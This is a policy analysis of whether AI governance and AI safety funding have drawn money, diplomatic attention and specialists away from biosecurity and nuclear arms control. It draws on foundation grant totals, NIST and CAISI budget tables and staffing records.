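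There is less historical support for the idea that technical cooperation builds trust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, examines American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The governments could share information about simple technologies fairly freely, but complex ones required them to work closely together and risk exposing secrets, which took a high degree of trust beforehand. Advanced AI looks like a complex case, so talks on it may require the trust that supporters hope they will build.

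### The case against

Linking AI and nuclear negotiations could also make agreement on either harder to reach. One work in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for an Atomic Development Authority, as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. Belfield's scheme would allow exports of the best AI chips only to countries that the new agency had certified. Because the United States leads in chips and already restricts their sale to China, Chinese officials could easily see the scheme as a similar attempt to preserve American dominance in AI. If it were packaged with warhead limits, they would have a reason to refuse both.

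The American vote in 2025 shows that the same problem can come from the United States. An administration that opposes international control of AI may vote against a nuclear safety measure because its title mentions AI. Arms control supporters who tied their cause to AI for publicity would then have gained a second set of opponents.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary whose writers have ties to the US Defense Department, shares Klein and Patrick's doubt that nuclear methods suit AI. It argues that even chips, AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, are smuggled, and that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical measures. Belfield had already answered part of this objection, reporting that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in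 making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Both may be right, since having only a handful of factories makes chips easy to count when they leave the plant but does little to stop buyers from reselling them. Work on an IAEA for AI would also take effort away from nuclear diplomacy if foreign ministries assign the same people to both.

New AI meetings are likely to strain small foreign ministries first, since the biological weapons talks already stretch their staff. In late 2026, the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva ended on 21 November and the nuclear ban conference ended on 4 December, three days before the biological talks resumed. The General Assembly was handling its own disarmament resolutions in the same season. Every new AI meeting leaves diplomats less time for these other talks. Large delegations can divide the work, so the loss falls mainly on governments that already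 have the least influence over nuclear weapons.

The risks of linking AI and nuclear negotiations depend on how much governments try to link. A short promise on human control, a crisis line or a shared method for testing software does not require agreement on chips or warheads, and a government can refuse one without disrupting anything else. In a grand bargain covering both AI and nuclear arsenals, a dispute over either subject could lead any participant to walk out. The 2024 statement is one of the more modest measures, and the two governments agreed on it quickly by leaving out any means of verification.

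## Whether AI has taken money and staff from biosecurity and nuclear work

Diplomats' hours are hard to count, but many funders publish their spending, which helps show whether AI has reduced the funding for older work or only its share of the total. The largest private funder of AI safety has increased its biosecurity grants nearly as fast as its AI grants. Private donors now give much less to nuclear work than they once did, but most of that decline came before the AI boom. Governments spend too little on AI safety for it to explain their cuts elsewhere.

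### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It published these totals for its grant commitments in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | AI safety and security | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
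| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (forecast for the year) | Over $150 million (by September) | About 13%, probably more by December |

The 2026 row compares a twelve-month forecast with a count of biosecurity grants for only eight or nine months. At the same pace, those grants would pass $200 million by December, and biosecurity's share would be about 17 per cent. This is a rough estimate because large grants arrive unevenly. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

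The AI figures cover technical research, security and training new people, and seem to leave out AI policy grants. Adding those would lower biosecurity's share in every year. The totals are commitments that the foundation may pay out over several years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

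On these figures there was no relative crowding out in 2025, and it is too early to say for 2026. Absolute crowding out looks unlikely, because biosecurity grants grew at least fivefold in two years. They might have grown faster if Coefficient Giving had cared less about AI. But the foundation is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare this year, and it explains the expansion partly by a wave of new donations it expects. It evidently did not have to cut anything to pay for a billion dollars of AI grants, as a foundation with a fixed budget would have.

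The foundation says its main limit is staff time. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after a first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. If AI proposals take up most of the staff's hours, a promising biosecurity project could wait or never be considered, even while total biosecurity funding rises. The published figures can't show how often that happens.

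Most private money for biosecurity comes from funders other than Coefficient Giving. A rough estimate in early 2024 put the total at about $1 billion a year, though this could be off by perhaps a factor of two or three in either direction. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each gave over $300 million, mainly for disease surveillance, vaccines and research into how germs cause illness. Their programmes long predate concern about chatbots and don't depend on Coefficient Giving's priorities.

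Work on the worst possible pandemics, such as one a terrorist starts with an engineered virus, is more exposed to losing money to AI. More than 80 per cent of its private funding probably came from Coefficient Giving and other donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. These donors are also the people who worry most about AI. If they lost interest in biosecurity, few others would be ready to replace them.

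### Two smaller funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, allocated about $34 million in 2025. By a rough sorting of its 89 grantees, about $29 million (86 per cent) went to AI and about $2.6 million (7.5 per cent) to biosecurity. Other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, received about $160,000. In earlier rounds, AI was already the fund's largest cause, but the fund gave more to nuclear risk and general disaster preparation than it did in 2025. Those rounds have not been broken down as carefully, so the size of the change is uncertain.

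Some of the fund's past grantees have switched to AI in the last year or two. A donor who supports the same organisation every year may therefore move money from one hazard to another without deciding to.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, says on its website that it welcomes applications on pandemics and nuclear conflict. One applicant noticed that it had funded almost nothing outside AI and biosecurity for years. A fund manager confirmed this and added that even biosecurity grants had become fairly rare. The manager said the fund still considers other proposals and supports whatever looks most promising.

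These two funds offer the clearest signs that donors who once spread their money more widely now prefer AI, but the sums are small. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose by $35 million between 2024 and 2025, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes together. Biosecurity as a whole gained from the donors most concerned with AI, but nuclear work did not, because Coefficient Giving has no comparable programme for it.

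### Why nuclear donors left

The MacArthur Foundation had supported nuclear security since the 1980s, and its early grants helped fund research that led to Cooperative Threat Reduction. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field. It spread a last round of grants, worth over $30 million, across 2020 to 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*.

Toma (2022) reports in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, including about $15 million a year from MacArthur. Several organisations had few large donors besides MacArthur. According to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding*, the nuclear field suffered most when MacArthur closed a group of its programmes.

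Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues began to fall before MacArthur's announcement. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants. They rise from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fall to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Donors often report late, so the 2021 figure may be too low, and a few large multi-year grants may have inflated the 2018 figure. Even so, funding was falling well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

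MacArthur's reasons also had little to do with AI. In the 2010s it invested heavily in reducing the world's stocks of bomb material, but outside evaluators could not see how the programme would reach its long-term goals. Some people in the field think this disappointment drove the foundation out of nuclear work, while others blame internal politics and new priorities. It wasn't short of money. *Transparency for Accountability* (2026) gives the foundation's budget for charitable spending in 2026 as $622 million, so it could afford to return to nuclear work.

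AI had more to do with the shortfall that followed. Toma expected a funding gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. That money was to come from the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Longview's nuclear programme had about $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Open Philanthropy could have filled the gap, but it had raised its standard for new grants and chosen to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity.

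*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) estimates that private donors were giving nuclear security perhaps $30 million a year by early 2024. Subtracting MacArthur's $15 million from Toma's $47 million leaves $32 million, so other donors had replaced hardly any of MacArthur's money. Todd did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously wrong to stay out of nuclear security. He leaned towards seeing AI and extreme pandemics as more urgent, and noted that small grants in an unfamiliar field take up staff time that could go into larger grants elsewhere.

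That argument has grown stronger as AI grants have grown larger. Twelve nuclear projects funded in January 2026 received about $450,000 each on average, while Coefficient Giving recently gave $160 million to a single new AI research organisation. Even if investigating a nuclear project takes only a tenth as long, it uses far more staff time per dollar. AI grants therefore move more money per hour of staff time, whatever the relative size of the dangers. A smaller donor with one or two nuclear specialists would not face the same choice.

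The twelve projects won funding from a new consortium that the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Carnegie, Longview and other donors pledged up to $10.2 million. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, told Axios in *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that people might look back on this moment as the field's revival.

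The consortium's first grant round suggests that nuclear work needs much more money than is available. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications and $5.44 million in awards. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the awards covered about 8 per cent of that. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in August 2026 would have funded all the promising proposals five times over.

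Carnegie announced another $8.2 million for twenty organisations on the same day, in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). The two sums total at most $13.6 million, less than MacArthur alone used to give in a year. They exclude some donors, and there is no reliable total for 2025 or 2026.

Nuclear philanthropy has clearly shrunk in absolute terms. AI did not cause the main loss, but it probably helps explain why newer donors have not replaced the lost money. It also now influences what those donors fund. Longview gives particular attention to the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, although none of the twelve winning projects in its first round has AI in its title and three concern weapons in space. Nuclear specialists may find it easier to raise money to study military AI than to study, say, Pakistan's arsenal, but the first round does not show that this has happened.

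### NIST's laboratories

Private donors with enough money can expand all their programmes at once. Agencies have less freedom to do this. NIST is the best place to look for a direct trade-off between AI and biology, because it houses CAISI and also has to carry out the new DNA screening rules. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists funding and posts by programme.

| NIST programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Posts, 2025 | Posts, 2026 | Posts, 2027 request |
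|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $51.0m | $56.0m | $73.0m | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Biotechnology | $41.1m | $57.4m | $38.0m | 163 | 150 | 150 |
| Quantum technology | $62.0m | $90.0m | $62.0m | 141 | 130 | 130 |
| Core measurement | $388.8m | $332.0m | $284.7m | 1,308 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| All laboratory programmes | $857.2m | $843.9m | $729.2m | 2,675 | 2,450 | 2,484 |

Biotechnology and AI both gained funding in 2026, although Congress cut the total for NIST's laboratories. Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI and let it use up to $10 million of that for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. A minimum like this shifts any cut onto other programmes. In March, NIST (2026) said it would protect its priority technologies, which include biotechnology, and spread the reduction over the rest. Core measurement, the work that keeps instruments accurate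 across American industry, lost $57 million. AI's $5 million gain could explain less than a tenth of that loss.

The White House's request for 2027 looks worse for biology. AI is the only laboratory programme that would grow, by $16 million, while biotechnology would lose $20 million, a 35 per cent cut after inflation. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes money moving away from cybersecurity, standards and tax enforcement while AI and quantum research gain. The request is a reasonable place to start looking for evidence that AI is crowding out biosecurity.

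The request would cut about $145 million from other laboratory programmes, nine times what it would add to AI, so the AI increase could account for only a small part of the cuts. If those programmes funded the increase in proportion to their cuts, about $2.3 million would come from biotechnology, which would lose another $18 million for other reasons. NIST's quantum programme would lose $29.5 million even though the administration calls quantum technology a priority.

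The official reasons for the cuts do not include paying for AI either. NIST says that the biotechnology cut will let it meet its legal duties at the lowest cost. The administration defended the larger cut to the whole agency by accusing it of pursuing "a radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Congressional Research Service, in its *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, calculates that the request would cut funding for the main science agencies by 31 per cent and raise the Justice Department's by 13 per cent. The official reasons may not be the only ones, but a cut this broad can be explained without an AI programme.

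The request would put the biotechnology budget less than 8 per cent below its 2025 level, which Congress has since raised. The cut would affect staff far more than that figure suggests, because the request keeps all 150 posts and takes the money from contracts, grants, supplies and equipment. If a biotechnology post costs the average for NIST's AI, quantum and biotechnology programmes, about $238,000 a year with benefits, staff would take up roughly $33 million of the requested $38 million. That would leave $5 million for everything else, which cost about $25 million before the cut.

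The White House drew up this request about seven months before its DNA screening policy gave NIST new duties without guaranteed funding. NIST would need laboratory supplies and contractors for those duties, so the laboratories may have to drop other biological work. One biosecurity task would then displace another, and AI would be only a distant cause.

Congress has not settled the figures. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) compares the White House request with a House version that would give the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the budget year. The President also proposed deep cuts to science for 2026, and Congress refused most of them.

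Supporters of AI funding have sometimes lobbied for NIST as a whole. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations signed the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asked Congress to fund CAISI and to raise NIST's budget above its current $1.85 billion. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* made a similar request on biosecurity grounds, because the administration was proposing to cut the budgets of NIST and CAISI while relying on them to carry out its AI plan. If such groups succeed, measurement scientists who never work on AI would also benefit.

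### Other government budgets

CAISI is too small to have taken much from other fields. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The American government spent about $24 billion on biodefence and pandemic preparedness in 2023, on a broad definition, and CAISI's whole budget would be about 0.04 per cent of that.

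The large cuts to American biosecurity had causes other than AI. In August 2025 the health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, claiming that such vaccines protected poorly against infections like COVID-19 and influenza. The projects were worth nearly $500 million, about fifty times CAISI's annual budget. The White House biosecurity offices had already closed in a general reduction of the federal workforce.

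Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year. According to the government's 2023 strategy, Britain spends about £1.5 billion a year on biological security across health, farming and defence. Even if all the institute's money had been taken from that spending, the loss would be about 4 per cent. Britain has also cut its foreign aid, which pays for disease surveillance in poorer countries, but ministers said they did so to raise defence spending.

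The pattern is similar for nuclear security programmes. Congress gave the NNSA's non-proliferation work about $2.6 billion in 2024, and the White House asked for about $2.3 billion for 2026. It also asked for a large increase for the agency's warhead programmes, which compete with non-proliferation for money far more directly than AI testing does. The $28.4 million federal investment in the agency's computing was extra money, equal to about 1 per cent of the non-proliferation budget.

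The proposed increase is larger if AI policy is defined more broadly. The 2027 request would add $215 million, thirteen times the increase for CAISI, to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces controls on exports such as advanced AI chips. The bureau would spend the money on new enforcement agents and on investigations of imports, including semiconductors. Some of that is AI governance, but most of it would fit a trade policy unrelated to fears about AI.

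Spending on the use of AI may compete with biosecurity and nuclear work more than spending on AI safety does. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, while the President's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the total falls, the $5 billion will have to displace other spending unless Congress adds money. Some of it may go to biologists who use AI to design vaccines, so we will need several years of grant records to see whether biosecurity lost or gained.

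### Where the specialists work

Staff records show little direct movement from biology to AI inside NIST. Between 2025 and 2026 its biotechnology programme lost 13 posts, or 8 per cent, about the same share as the laboratories as a whole. AI gained 12 posts, while all other programmes together lost 237. Without the AI expansion, NIST could have saved at most about one in twenty of those 237 posts.

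CAISI's plans for 2027 would not take many biologists either. In its request, CAISI cites biological and chemical threats as a reason to grow, but the 34 new posts are mostly for AI researchers, evaluators, engineers and computer specialists. Two are for experts in cyberattacks and two for physical scientists, and none has "biologist" or "chemist" in its title. The institute instead buys much of its expertise in biology and chemistry. In October 2025 Signature Science (2025), a Texas consultancy that studies chemical and biological threats, announced an agreement to develop tests of AI models for CAISI, with orders totaling up to $3 million.

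A contract like this can still take up the time of scarce specialists. A toxicologist who spends a month trying to get dangerous answers out of a chatbot isn't available to advise a health department during that month. But the contract may also pay for another toxicologist. Biodefence grants after 2001 drew new researchers into the field, along with some who left other work. The firm began selling AI safety advice in 2023, but it does not say how many of its specialists have moved to that work or whether it has replaced them.

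Higher pay is likely to draw people towards AI. CAISI's senior technical posts for 2027 have average salaries of $143,913 or $169,279, and AI companies can offer much more. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to raise salaries to compete for the best candidates. It also says that AI safety and biosecurity have more good projects than people to do them, so a virologist who leaves a biosecurity group to test AI models may be hard to replace quickly.

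Nuclear work, by contrast, seems to have people and ideas but not enough money, with nearly 500 applications for twelve awards. Toma predicted in 2022 that MacArthur's exit would cause a severe and perhaps irreversible brain drain. Nobody seems to have counted how many nuclear experts left or how many of them went to AI. People also move from AI to nuclear work. Matthew Gentzel, one of the two managers of Longview's nuclear fund, previously worked as a policy researcher with OpenAI and for a US government commission on AI.

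The best evidence that people have changed fields comes not from payroll data but from Todd's conversations with more than 25 people, most of them senior managers or researchers, at two conferences in early 2024. He concluded that AI safety had grown partly because organisations had redirected existing staff, and gave the example of Rethink Priorities, a research group that had started an AI policy think tank. He guessed that at least 60 per cent of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risk went to AI or problems arising from it, and said that even the movement's biosecurity specialists were concentrating on the overlap with AI.

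Todd's sample was small and came from one movement, and he has a particular interest in AI. But the movement is a major source of recruits for work on extreme pandemics. He reported that some groups had begun advertising AI safety instead of effective altruism because it attracted more people. Coefficient Giving now sends newcomers to courses and career advice on AI. A biology student who asks such groups for career advice may therefore hear about testing chatbots before vaccines or hospital ventilation. This could reduce the supply of biosecurity specialists for years without anyone resigning, and a survey of people already in the field would not show it.

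CAISI has had trouble keeping its staff. In April 2026 the administration dismissed a new director within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned a few months later. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. The centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also stopped publishing its findings. NIST had told Congress that it would publish eight evaluations of leading models in 2027 with the extra money for AI and four without it.

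The House science committee approved a bill in June to write the federal AI security centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent legal basis might make the centre's jobs more attractive and would let it recruit more widely. The federal laboratories that test for germs and nuclear material would then have a steadier competitor for the same few people.
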